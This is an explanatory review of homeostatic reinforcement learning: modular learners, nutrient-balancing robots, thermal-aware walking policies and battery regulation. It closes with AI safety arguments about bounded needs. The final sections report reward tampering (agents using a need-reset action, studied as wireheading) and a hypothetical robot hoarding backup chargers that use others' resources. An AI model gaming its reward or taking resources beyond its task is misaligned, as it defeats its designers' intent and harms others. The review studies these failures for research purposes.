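Reinforcement learning offers two ways to resolve a conflict between needs. One is to resolve it in the reward, as Keramati and Gutkin's theory does by combining all the deviations into one drive. A single Q-learner learns one set of values from that reward, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value.

A modular agent resolves the conflict later, when it chooses an action. It has a separate learner for each need $i$, with its own drive $D_i$, its own reward $r_i = D_i(h_i) - D_i(h_i')$ and its own values:

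$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the prediction error by which a value moves. The single learner's rule is the same without the subscripts. The modular agent adds up the learners' values for each action and takes the action with the largest total:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

For example, if the food learner assigns left a value of 5 and right a value of 1, and the water learner assigns left 2 and right 4, the totals are 7 for left and 5 for right, so the agent goes left.

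*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* sets out the general form of this method, in which each learner can have its own discount factor and its own description of the state. Separate descriptions can greatly reduce the amount of learning needed. If an agent has four needs with ten levels each, a single learner covering all four must handle 10,000 combinations of levels, while a learner that observes only its own need must handle ten levels.

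### Four needs on a grid

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in a simulated grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner, about ten steps from the next. The agent's input was the resource levels in the 3-by-3 block of squares around it and its own four internal levels, and it could move in four directions. Each internal level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The resources never ran out. Each run was a single episode of 30,000 steps, so the agents had to learn while their internal levels were falling.

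The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one per need, with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, the same as the single network. Every network received all the inputs, so the modular agent didn't have the advantage of simpler state descriptions. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the single learner.

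Dulberg and colleagues first varied the amount of deliberate exploration. Both agents normally chose the action with the highest value but sometimes acted at random. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over 10,000 steps in the longest schedule and was 1% almost from the start in the shortest. They scored each agent by its average total deviation over the second half of the run. The single learner did better the longer it explored. The modular agent did about equally well with any schedule, and with almost no deliberate exploration it matched or beat the best single learners.

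A proposed explanation is that each learner explores while another is in control. When the water learner's values decide the next move, the food learner gets data from places its own values would not have led to. It can learn from this data because Q-learning can use any action, whichever learner's values led to it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the benefit, not this mechanism.

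In the second experiment, random actions fell to 1% over 5,000 steps. The single learner overshot its set points and took longer than the modular agent to reach stable levels. At step 15,000, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth internal level at 20, far above anything either agent had experienced. The single learner lost control of the other three needs and did not clearly recover, but the modular agent kept them stable. They plotted averages over 50 trained agents of each kind.

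The drive function probably explains much of this breakdown. The single learner used Keramati and Gutkin's drive with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. Suppose one need is 2 units short and the others are at their set points. Gaining one unit then earns a reward of 3. Once the fourth level is stuck 15 units above its set point, the same gain earns

$$\sqrt{15^4 + 2^4} - \sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} \approx 0.03$$

The single learner's reward has almost vanished, while the modular agent's is still 3 because each of its drives is the square of a single gap. The experiment therefore changed the reward as well as the architecture. A single learner rewarded for reducing the plain sum of squared gaps would be a fairer comparison, but the preprint doesn't include one. The same control would matter in a test with more needs, because the combined drive also shrinks the reward for each need as others are added. When four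 needs have equal gaps, a small improvement in one earns half the reward it would earn alone.

The task was also easy in that an agent loses little by switching often. Walking from one corner to the next uses only 0.04 units of each resource, against a set point of 5.

Dulberg and colleagues published a larger study the following year, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). They found the same advantages in exploration and robustness across various environments, and modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew. Based on supporting analyses, they attributed the robustness and scaling to the built-in exploration and to more efficient representations in the networks. The title refers to the old idea that a person consists of several selves, which they suggest may have a similar explanation.

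### When separate learners get stuck

Adding up the learners' values works well when the agent has to compromise in a single step. Suppose it is at a junction and can take only one of three paths. The left path leads to food worth 10 to the food learner, and the right path leads to water worth 10 to the water learner. The path straight ahead leads to smaller portions of both, worth 6 to each learner. The total is 12 for straight ahead and 10 for each of the other paths, so the agent correctly goes straight ahead.

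Suppose the agent can also wait at the junction without penalty, and the discount factor is 0.9. The food learner values waiting at $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the maximum in its update is calculated as if the agent will go left on the next step. The water learner also values waiting at 9, as if the agent will go right. The total for waiting is 18, so the agent waits. The totals are the same on the next step, so it waits again. A single learner with the summed rewards would value waiting at $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$ and go straight ahead.

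The modular agent fails because each learner computes its values as if it alone will control what happens next. The risk is greatest when one action has to serve two needs at once and the agent can put off the choice. With Dulberg and colleagues' discount factor of 0.5, the total for waiting would be only 10, and the agent would not get stuck. Their success therefore doesn't show that the method would work with a longer horizon, which an agent needs if its resources are far apart.

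One remedy is to replace the maximum in each learner's update with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. This is the rule in an algorithm called SARSA, and Sprague and Ballard proposed a modular version in 2003. If the agent goes straight ahead after waiting, each learner values waiting at $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. The total is then 10.8, as it should be. (Konidaris and Barto also used SARSA, which Laurencon and colleagues criticise as unreliable with very short time steps.)

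### Walking and eating from homeostatic reward

The agents on the grid chose among four ready-made moves, but an animal also has to learn to control its muscles. *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, a 2024 paper in *Neural Networks* by Yoshida, Daikoku and others, trained simulated bodies to do this with homeostatic reward. The designers supplied the body and the reward. Yoshida and colleagues summarise this line of work in their nutrition study and say that such agents learned to walk, find their way and look for food according to their internal state. The 2025 review describes whole-body movement as a side effect of regulation, since an agent has to move to eat.

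The nutrition study asked whether such agents also eat like animals over long periods. Biologists study this by giving an animal a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients, so that it can't get the right amount of both. Suppose an animal would ideally eat 10 units each of a red and a blue nutrient, but its only food has three parts red to one part blue. Researchers have described three ways in which animals compromise:

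| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 12 | 4 | Gets as near as it can to the ideal point |
| Equal distance | 15 | 5 | Overeats red by as much as it undereats blue |
| No interaction | 30 | 10 | Meets its need for blue and ignores red |

Yoshida and colleagues trained their four-legged robot separately under three sets of metabolic rules, with the same reward and learning algorithm each time. In the first, the two nutrients were independent. In the second, an excess of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other. In the third, the body held one nutrient constant whatever the robot ate. The designers supplied the body, the metabolism, the reward, and sensors giving the direction and distance of food of each colour. The robot had to learn how to move its joints, how to reach food and which colour to eat. Each training run used up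 to 150 million time steps, or about 87 days of simulated time.

Yoshida and colleagues then turned off learning and tested each robot for 8,000 steps on foods with various nutrient ratios. A robot that began at its set point and ate nothing would die after about 6,700 steps. The robots' total intakes followed the closest-distance, equal-distance and no-interaction patterns respectively, all of which occur in locusts. The averages include only robots that survived the test.

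The robots with independent nutrients departed from the expected pattern when the food was rich in the red nutrient. In training, blue food had supplied the blue nutrient. In the test, food of every colour had the same contents, but a robot short of the blue nutrient kept choosing blue food and took in even more of the red one. It had learned to use colour as a guide to nutrients, and its fixed policy couldn't adapt when colour no longer indicated them.

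In another experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the independent metabolism but raised the weight of blue relative to red in the drive from 1:1 to 16:1. As blue's weight increased, the robots' behaviour shifted from closest distance towards no interaction. The example above shows why. An animal that minimises the weighted squared distance from its ideal eats 12 units of red and 4 of blue at equal weights, but 22.8 of red and 7.6 of blue at 16:1. A designer can therefore set an agent's priorities by weighting its drive, without programming specific behaviours.

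The patterns are only partly a discovery. The reward was based on squared distance from a set point, so successful learning should produce the closest-distance pattern, and Yoshida and colleagues chose the second metabolism because biologists had proposed it as an explanation of the equal-distance pattern. The study shows that the theory can accommodate all three patterns, but not which one a given species will follow. The robots did, however, produce these patterns through thousands of small joint movements, with no reward for walking or for reaching food as such.

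### Stocking up

An agent that has to travel between sources can reduce its deviation by eating more than it needs before it leaves. In the corridor, each level swings by 25 units even with the shortest sustainable visits. If the agent leaves the food exactly at its set point, it comes back 25 units short, and its average squared deviation over the trip is about 208. If it leaves 12.5 units above the set point, it comes back 12.5 units short, and the average is about 52, a quarter as much. Eating past the set point earns a negative reward, but the agent more than recovers this loss later if it doesn't discount future rewards too steeply.

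Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler (2025), in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, found that when resources were sparse, simulated agents with several needs stocked up on one resource before setting off for another. The researchers supplied the set points, the rates at which the internal variables fell, and a cost function that combined deviations from the set points with the effort of moving but did not specifically reward planning or hoarding. They calculated the best policy directly in one-dimensional worlds. In two-dimensional worlds, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful neural networks.

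Ciceri and colleagues found that the agents' behaviour could be broken down into a few simpler policies, each serving one need, with the internal state determining which was active. They also found that a change in set point could cause a sudden switch from one strategy to another in the same environment. Two animals of the same species might therefore behave very differently because their needs differ slightly. The conference abstract gives no figures for how large or common these effects were.

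The division into single-need policies resembles a modular agent, but separate Q-learners should do badly at stocking up. A food learner computes its values as if the agent could stay by the food and eat whenever it needs to, so those values include no benefit from building up a reserve before a trip to the water. A single learner, or modules trained on the agent's actual next actions, could learn to expect the trip.

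## Robots that regulate battery charge and temperature

Robots recharged themselves long before homeostatic reinforcement learning existed. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small three-wheeled machines in Bristol, which he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit with two vacuum tubes. With a charged battery, a tortoise drove towards moderate light and turned away from bright light. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the bright lamp in the tortoise's hutch no longer repelled it. The tortoise drove in, met the charging contacts and came out once it had charged. The tortoises regulated their charge without learning, and Walter built his learning circuits separately.

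In the 1990s David McFarland, who had run the experiments on thirsty birds, and his colleague Emmet Spier studied robots that have to keep themselves running while they work for someone else. They described a basic cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. A robot is self-sufficient if it never falls into an energy deficit it can't recover from. Recharging too often leaves little time for work, but a robot that recharges too late runs out of energy and stops permanently. The internal variable was again energy, and the work focused mainly on decision rules that a designer supplies, such as multiplying the size of a need by the availability of the resource that meets it.

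In the early 2000s, Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe developed the Cyber Rodents in Japan, small wheeled robots with cameras that searched the floor for battery packs. The robots used reinforcement learning, typically with a reward for capturing a pack. They could also exchange programs over an infrared link, which let the researchers study how evolution might tune learning.

### How torque heats a motor

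Work on battery charge goes back further, but the best current measurements are of motor heat. Robots already monitor both, as the science news service AlphaGalileo notes in *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, though a reading usually only triggers a preset response. In a walking robot, a protection circuit often limits a motor that gets too hot, which leaves the robot unable to walk.

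The heat comes mainly from current in the motor's windings. Torque is roughly proportional to current, and heat is proportional to the square of current, so a motor that produces twice the torque generates four times the heat. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, start from the standard model of a single motor:

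$$C\,\dot{T} = -\frac{T - T_E}{R_{th}} + I^2 R_d$$

Here $T$ is the motor's temperature, $\dot{T}$ is its rate of change, and $T_E$ is the temperature of the surroundings. $C$ is the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, $R_{th}$ is its resistance to losing heat, $I$ is the current, and $R_d$ is the electrical resistance of the windings. The first term on the right is cooling and the second is heating. A hotter motor cools faster, so under a steady load the temperature rises until cooling balances heating.

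Müller, Knoop and colleagues, in *Olaf*, give actual numbers for a motor. Their robot, built at Disney, is a walking version of the snowman from the film *Frozen*, 89 centimetres tall, with a large head on a slim neck. The small motors in the neck sit under a costume and often overheated in early experiments. From 20 minutes of recordings, Müller and colleagues fitted the model

$$\dot{T} = -0.038\,(T - 43.9) + 0.377\,\tau^2$$

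where $\tau$ is torque in newton-metres and $\dot{T}$ is in degrees per second. The fitted temperature of the surroundings, 43.9 °C, is presumably so high because of the costume. A steady torque of 1.9 newton-metres would bring the motor to about 80 °C. At 3 newton-metres it would settle at about 133 °C, and if it started at 50 °C it would pass 80 °C after about 12 seconds. Over a ten-minute recording that Müller and colleagues had not used for fitting, the model's predictions were off by an average of 1.9 °C.

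A four-legged robot needs a larger model because its motors are packed closely together and warm each other. Qian and colleagues modelled the Unitree A1, a commercial robot with twelve leg motors. Their model tracks 14 temperatures, those of the motors, the onboard computer and the surroundings, and calculates the heat flow between neighbours. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance with Residual Policy* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, presents a later version that includes the extra cooling from air moving past a walking robot. The later version's mean squared error is below 2.5, so its typical error is at most about 1.6 °C.

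The simulators in which robots learn to walk don't normally track motor temperature, so the researchers add a thermal model that updates it 50 times a second. This model runs only during training. On the real robot, sensors supply the temperatures, and the policy has no separate model of the robot's internal state.

### Temperature in the policy's input and reward

In Qian and colleagues' design, the policy receives the commanded speed, the robot's rotation and tilt, the position and speed of every joint, its own last action and the twelve motor temperatures. It outputs a target angle for each joint, which a simple controller turns into torques. An encoder network also summarises the last six sets of readings. The policy has interoception in the simplest sense, because its inputs include the motor temperatures.

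The reward is harder to design, because motors warm and cool much more slowly than a robot takes steps. Qian and colleagues trained their policy in episodes of 20 seconds, too short for a hot motor to cool much. If the penalty depended on the temperature itself, it would mostly reflect how hot the motor was at the start, which the policy can't change. Müller and colleagues dealt with this by limiting how fast the temperature may rise:

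$$\dot{T} \le \kappa\,(T_{max} - T)$$

Engineers call such a condition a control barrier function. For Olaf's neck, the limit $T_{max}$ is 80 °C and the constant $\kappa$ is 0.312. The motor may warm by up to 1.56 degrees per second at 75 °C and by up to 0.31 at 79 °C. At 80 °C it may not warm at all, and above that it has to cool. The penalty is the amount by which the motor's warming rate exceeds the allowed rate. At 75 °C, a torque of 3 newton-metres warms the motor by about 2.2 degrees per second, which is about 0.65 more than allowed. At 60 °C, the same torque incurs no penalty.

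Müller and colleagues used the thermal model to choose $\kappa$ so that the policy can always satisfy the condition by switching the motor off. For the policy and the reward, they treat any temperature above 85 °C as 85 °C, and at that temperature the condition requires cooling at 1.56 °C per second. A motor that produces no torque cools at the same rate, $0.038 \times (85 - 43.9) \approx 1.56$ °C per second.

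This penalty depends on an internal variable, but it isn't a homeostatic reward as Keramati and Gutkin define it, because further cooling doesn't reduce the penalty once the condition holds. A motor at 30 °C incurs the same penalty as one at 60 °C.

Olaf's policy also has to imitate an animator's movements. In the main test, the robot looked up while slowly turning its head from side to side, which strains the motor that tilts the neck. Under a policy trained without the thermal penalty, this motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the researchers stopped the test to protect the motor. With the penalty, the robot performed the same motion for an hour. Over the last minute, the motor averaged 77.3 °C and the joints were off their targets by an average of 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees.

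The policy reduced torque well before the motor reached 80 °C. Close to the limit, it moved the head towards a more level position, which took extra torque at first but less afterwards. The policy had therefore learned to heat the motor more at first to reduce heating later, as a homeostatic agent may allow a larger deviation now to reduce the total deviation.

### Walking with a load

Qian and colleagues used the same kind of penalty for the A1, with a limit of 60 °C for every motor. They trained 8,192 simulated robots in parallel and gave them random loads and pushes, because an unloaded A1 rarely overheats. Many runs began with the motors near the limit. The baseline was a policy trained without the temperature reward.

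In hardware tests, each policy controlled an A1 that carried 3 kilograms on its back and walked on flat ground at 1 metre per second. Under the baseline, the front-left knee motor overheated and the robot stopped after about 7 minutes. Under the thermal-aware policy, every motor stayed below 60 °C and the robot walked until its battery was empty, which took over 27 minutes according to the abstract and more than 26 according to the results section.

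The second figure measures battery life, so the motors might have lasted longer. The tests also took place outdoors and the motors started at different temperatures, so the comparison is not fully controlled. A cooler start only delays overheating, but cooler weather would also lower the temperature at which the motors settle.

To find out how the policy reduced heat, Qian and colleagues compared the two gaits in simulation with an extra 4-kilogram load on one side. The thermal-aware policy took quicker steps and carried the body higher and at a steeper pitch. Its joint torques were much lower, but its feet pushed on the ground about as hard. In this posture the same joint torque produces more upward force. (Standing is easier on a person's thighs than holding a half-squat, for a similar reason.)

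But the policy kept this cautious posture even when the motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. This weakens the case that sensing temperature helped. A policy that used one low-torque gait at all temperatures might have done as well on flat ground. A control trained with the thermal penalty but without the temperature readings would show how much the readings contribute.

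Wan and colleagues tried to make the behaviour depend on temperature by training in two stages. They first trained a policy to walk well on rough terrain, with no information about heat, and then froze it. A second network, called a residual policy, learned to add corrections:

$$\theta_{target} = \theta_0 + a^{nom} + a^{res}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the set of default joint angles, $a^{nom}$ is the output of the frozen policy and $a^{res}$ is the correction. The residual policy receives the motor temperatures as input. Its training penalizes large corrections, which discourages it from intervening unless a motor is getting hot.

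Its thermal reward multiplies the rate of warming by a negative number whose size depends on temperature. Wan and colleagues describe this weight as close to zero in a cool motor and rising exponentially above about 50 °C. The formula they print gives every temperature below 60 °C the same weight, but the description fits

$$r_{th} \propto -\dot{T}\,e^{-0.35\,(60 - T)}$$

which gives a weight of 1 at 60 °C, 0.03 at 50 °C and almost nothing at 30 °C. This is the rate at which the quantity $e^{-0.35(60-T)}/0.35$ falls. If that quantity is the drive, the reward is drive reduction in continuous time. The drive has no set point, since a cooler motor always has a lower drive, but in a cool motor it is too small to matter.

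In simulation, Wan and colleagues sent the robot up stairs and slopes with a 3-kilogram load, in 300 trials for each terrain. When the motors started at 30 °C, the two-stage policy did about as well as the original. When they started at 58 °C, the original policy overheated a motor in about 70% of trials and the two-stage policy in fewer than 10%. However, at this temperature the two-stage policy drifted off the planned path in about 70% of trials on stairs and 45% on slopes, because it limited the heat by turning the robot away from the commanded direction.

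A single policy performed worse. When Wan and colleagues fine-tuned one network to both walk and limit motor heat on rough terrain, the robot ended up standing still, which kept its motors cool but meant it no longer walked.

The outdoor test covered 650 metres of slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs, again with 3 kilograms on the robot's back. The original policy overheated the left front knee after about 5 minutes, less than halfway along the route. The two-stage policy completed the route in about 13 minutes with its hottest motor below 50 °C. That run ended because the route was finished, so its duration can't be compared with the 27 minutes in the earlier study. The motors never came near the temperature limit during the run, and the drifting seen in simulation remains untested on hardware.

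### When the task conflicts with recharging

An operator sets the A1's speed with a joystick, and a puppeteer controls Olaf remotely. Temperature only limits how their policies carry out these commands. In the first Unitree study, battery charge didn't limit the policy at all because it wasn't one of the inputs, so the robot managed its heat well but walked until its battery was flat.

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent's goal is to keep an internal variable, such as battery charge, near a set point. Suppose a robot is at its charger, which supplies 10 units of charge per step, and its owner wants a parcel delivered. The round trip takes 30 steps and uses 30 units. A conventional version of the robot gets 10 points for the delivery and loses 1,000 if its battery runs flat, so charge is a constraint on the delivery task. A homeostatic version has a set point of 80 units. Its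 drive is the distance between its current charge and that set point, and it is rewarded only for reducing that drive.

| Charge at the start | Charge as a limit | Charge as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Delivers the parcel and returns with 50 | Stays at the charger |
| 50 | Delivers the parcel and returns with 20 | Charges to 80 and stays |
| 25 | Charges to 35, delivers the parcel and returns with 5 | Charges to 80 and stays |

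The first robot recharges only when it has to, and delays a delivery only when its battery is too low for the trip. The second never delivers anything. If it set out with 80 units of charge, it would lose 30 points of reward on the way and regain them at the charger, but with any discounting the later gain is worth less than the earlier loss. Making the parcel more urgent doesn't change this, because the robot's reward function has no term for parcels.

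A designer can also add the reward for deliveries to the reward for reducing drive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trip from a charge of 80 lowers the discounted sum of drive reductions by about 4.1 points. If the robot hands over the parcel on the fifteenth step, a 10-point delivery is worth about 8.7 points after discounting, so the robot makes the trip. A 4-point delivery is worth only 3.5 points, so the robot stays at the charger even though its battery could easily cover the trip. A robot that treats charge only as a limit would make both deliveries.

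Treating an internal variable as a limit therefore differs most from treating it as a goal when the variable is well within its bounds, because a goal still affects behavior there and a limit doesn't. Near the bounds, the two designs can produce similar behavior. When the hot A1 turned off its path on the stairs, the limit outweighed the operator's command, even though the robot's purpose was to follow it. The form of the reward doesn't distinguish the designs either, since Wan and colleagues' thermal term can be read as drive reduction. Heat is a limit in their robot because the drive is negligible when the motor is cool and the rest of the reward is for walking as commanded.

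### Robots with homeostasis as the goal

*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes agents whose goal was to keep their battery in homeostasis. One of them used energy slowly enough to explore, but it stayed close to the charging stations and charged as fast as possible whenever its battery level deviated from the target. This was successful behavior under its reward, since exploring would only have increased the deviation.

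Many of these robots have needs that are simulated in software. The robot in *Hedonic quality or reward?* has energy and hydration levels that run from 0 to 100, with the set point at 100. Both deficits grow by 0.1 every quarter of a second. If they start at 20, the robot "dies" after 3 minutes and 20 seconds unless it finds both food and drink. Mini, the social robot in *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, can be hungry, thirsty, bored or tired. Its designers trained its decision-making in simulation and then ran it for 300 steps on the real robot. Mini's overall well-being rose from 50 to about 90 out of 100. It couldn't reach 100 because it can correct only one deficit at a time while the others grow. Such robots are useful for studying how needs compete, but failing to meet a simulated need doesn't damage the machine.

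An agent can also pursue homeostasis without learning from reward. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022) gives each need its own population of simulated neurons, which becomes more active as the internal variable moves away from its set point. The populations inhibit each other, so the most active one suppresses the rest and steers the agent. This could prevent the dithering that killed the agent in the corridor between food and water, because the population in control tends to stay in control. Once a need is met, the model can also briefly inhibit all the populations to make switching to another need easier.

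In one simulation the agent needed water and warmth, and the warm area shrank towards the far edge of the arena during the run. Over 50 runs, the agent's movements followed this change without any relearning. The paper presents this as an advantage over homeostatic reinforcement learning, where choosing between needs depends on learning. But the agent could sense gradients that led to each resource. A learning agent is most useful when no such gradient exists, for example when a robot's charger is behind shelves.

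Guerrero-Rosado, Amil and colleagues, in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots*, applied the same approach to an agent modelled on desert lizards, which regulate their body temperature by moving between warmer and cooler places. The agent balanced temperature against energy, hydration, security and mating. The team compared it with a control agent that had no interoception, using three measures from the 2022 paper: how close the internal variables stay to their set points, how evenly the agent serves its needs, and the mean squared deviation. The lizard-like agent did better on all three, but this is weak evidence for the design because the control agent could not sense its needs. A comparison with a trained homeostatic learner would be more informative. The team also built a "cautious" version that puts security ahead of its other needs.

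In their 2024 preprint, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi applied reinforcement learning to a real robot, with homeostasis as the goal. Their earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* (2023), used deep reinforcement learning to extend homeostatic reinforcement learning theory from small problems to rich sensory input and continuous motor control. Yoshida, who did his master's degree under Doya, writes on his research page, *Verum factum*, that he is interested in robots "with motivation grounded in their own bodies".

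In this approach, as with the simulated four-legged robot that balanced two nutrients, the designer does not command the robot to walk at a certain speed. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues cites the robot study as evidence that homeostatic reward is a robust source of motivation in real-world systems. Yoshida is also the first author of that study, and the review gives no measurements from the robot. The thermal studies do report walking times and temperatures against a baseline, so the hardware evidence is currently much stronger for using internal variables as limits than for using them as goals.

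## Whether needs that can be satisfied make agents better behaved

The homeostatic robot that sits at its charger with a full battery never delivers a parcel, but it also has no reason to knock down the shelves to deliver parcels faster. Some AI safety researchers consider this an advantage, arguing that an agent whose needs can be met will stop when it has enough and has little to gain from cheating. Other researchers argue that an agent with something to lose will adapt better and may learn to care for others.

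### Stopping at enough

An agent that earns one point for every coin has as much reason to collect the millionth coin as the first. A standard illustration in AI safety is an imaginary system that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goal has no upper limit. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that biological needs are different, because too much food is harmful even if food is all that counts. An agent with a set point should therefore stop by itself. It can also gain only a limited amount, so it has less reason to take extreme actions. Having several needs should help further, since extra food doesn't make up for a lack of water. (Animals do overeat very palatable food, so a set point isn't a firm stop even in biology.)

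However, an agent at its set point can still work to make sure it stays there. Suppose a robot has enough charge, but there is a 1% chance that its charger will fail and leave it 60 units short. Its expected shortfall is 0.6 units. If each backup charger cuts the chance of a shortfall by 90%, the first backup reduces the expected shortfall by 0.54 units, the second by 0.054 and the third by 0.0054. The total reduction can never exceed 0.6 units, but each additional backup still adds to it. The robot stops after two backups if the effort of installing each one lowers its reward by 0.01 units, but if installing them takes no effort, it always has a reason to add another.

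A set point therefore limits how much other reward an agent will give up for security, but it doesn't limit how much the agent will take when taking more doesn't reduce its other reward. The backups use floor space and electricity that belong to someone else, and the robot takes this into account only if the designer included it in the reward. Penalizing the robot for its own effort isn't enough, because it could set up a second machine to do the work. Pihlakas proposes giving the agent many objectives and making the penalty for violating a safety objective grow steeply, so that better performance can't make up for a serious violation. This should work for the side effects that the designer thought of.

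Pihlakas also built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can handle such goals. In one, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid senses how much food is in its body. It scores points for eating and loses points whenever the level is too low or too high. Another world adds drink, and in a simpler one only eating affects the score. The learning agents trained for about a million steps and then completed 100 test episodes of 400 steps each, with new layouts. The language model GPT-4o-mini had one practice episode, in which it could see its rewards, and one test episode.

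| Agent | Food without limit | Food within a range | Food and drink within ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| Deep Q-learning, best network | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

Deep Q-learning and GPT-4o-mini collected unlimited food almost perfectly but did no better than chance at keeping it within a range. The other two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, did no better at this. Using the same layout in training and testing helped only a little, with a best score of −72.91.

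These agents probably failed by starving, rather than by consuming without limit as a runaway maximiser would. GPT-4o-mini scored exactly twice as badly with two needs as with one. In the fixed layout, A2C got the same two scores, −92.75 and −185.50, with most of its network designs. An agent that never eats or drinks would get identical scores wherever the food is. An overeater's score would depend on how soon it reached the food, and it couldn't stand at the food and the water at the same time.

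The benchmark also measures only whether an agent can learn a homeostatic goal, not whether learning one makes it safer. The failures here don't show that such goals are too hard to learn, since Yoshida's simulated robots learned to stay within their bounds when they were rewarded for reducing drive and trained for much longer.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simple, long-running tasks, such as keeping one or several needs in range or balancing goals that have no limit. The models failed in systematic ways that resembled runaway optimisation, although people often assume that they are safer than reinforcement learners because they predict text instead of persistently pursuing a goal. In a post about the experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta conclude that the problem clearly affects language models too. A model may not stay within a limit just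 because the task has one, but the experiments don't show how a model would behave after training on a homeostatic reward.

### Tampering with a limited reward

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the signal that produces it, instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Agents should have less incentive to do this when the signal can provide only a limited amount of reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent earns up to 1 point for solving a puzzle, and less for a slower solution.

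The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew by a fixed amount $g$ at every step. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1, while grasping an object or opening a door lowered the matching need to or near zero. The drive $D$ was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. The agent received the fall in drive as extra reward. In some runs, one of the seven actions reset all three needs to zero.

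As in Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence proof, the discounted reward from the needs over an episode equals the starting drive minus a weighted average of the later drives. The drive is never negative, so this reward can't exceed the starting drive. An agent that doesn't solve the puzzle gets at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. An agent that resets them once and then solves DoorKey in 17 more steps gets nearly that much from its needs, plus about 0.82 from the puzzle at $\gamma = 0.99$. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle. In every setting with a reset action, the best solutions used it once or twice, still solved the puzzle, and were worth at least 1.46.

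Metoyer trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected. In some runs, PPO also normalised (rescaled) the differences between actual and expected outcomes within each batch of experience. Each setting had 20 training runs of 2 million steps. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

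| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents with a reset action usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of episodes. They collected 93 to 96% of the maximum reward from their needs but less than half of the total reward a good solution would have earned.

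It is debatable whether these agents learned to wirehead. Their choices stayed close to random, and a random agent would use the reset on about 14% of steps. They used it on only 6 to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27% when their needs grew faster. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, although the agents adjusted how often they reset to how fast their needs grew. Either way, the reset action caused the failure, since the runs with and without it were otherwise the same.

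In DoorKey with normalisation on, agents with no needs solved the puzzle in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs raised this to 20, but adding needs and a reset lowered it to 1. A satisfaction signal that the agent could refill itself was therefore worse than no signal. Metoyer limits this claim to that setting, although agents in KeyCorridor also did worse with needs and a reset (0 of 20 runs) than with no needs (20 of 20). The benefit of needs without a reset seems to come from rewarding useful steps, such as picking up the key. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, agents learned less well than with a standard novelty bonus.

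Charging for each reset restored the task. The test used DoorKey with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalisation on.

| Cost per reset | Solved | Share of steps spent resetting (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the puzzle, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011, which lies between the penalty that failed and the lowest one that worked. Agents still learned more slowly with a penalty of 0.1 than without a reset action. A designer must be able to detect tampering to penalize it, and may then be able to block it altogether.

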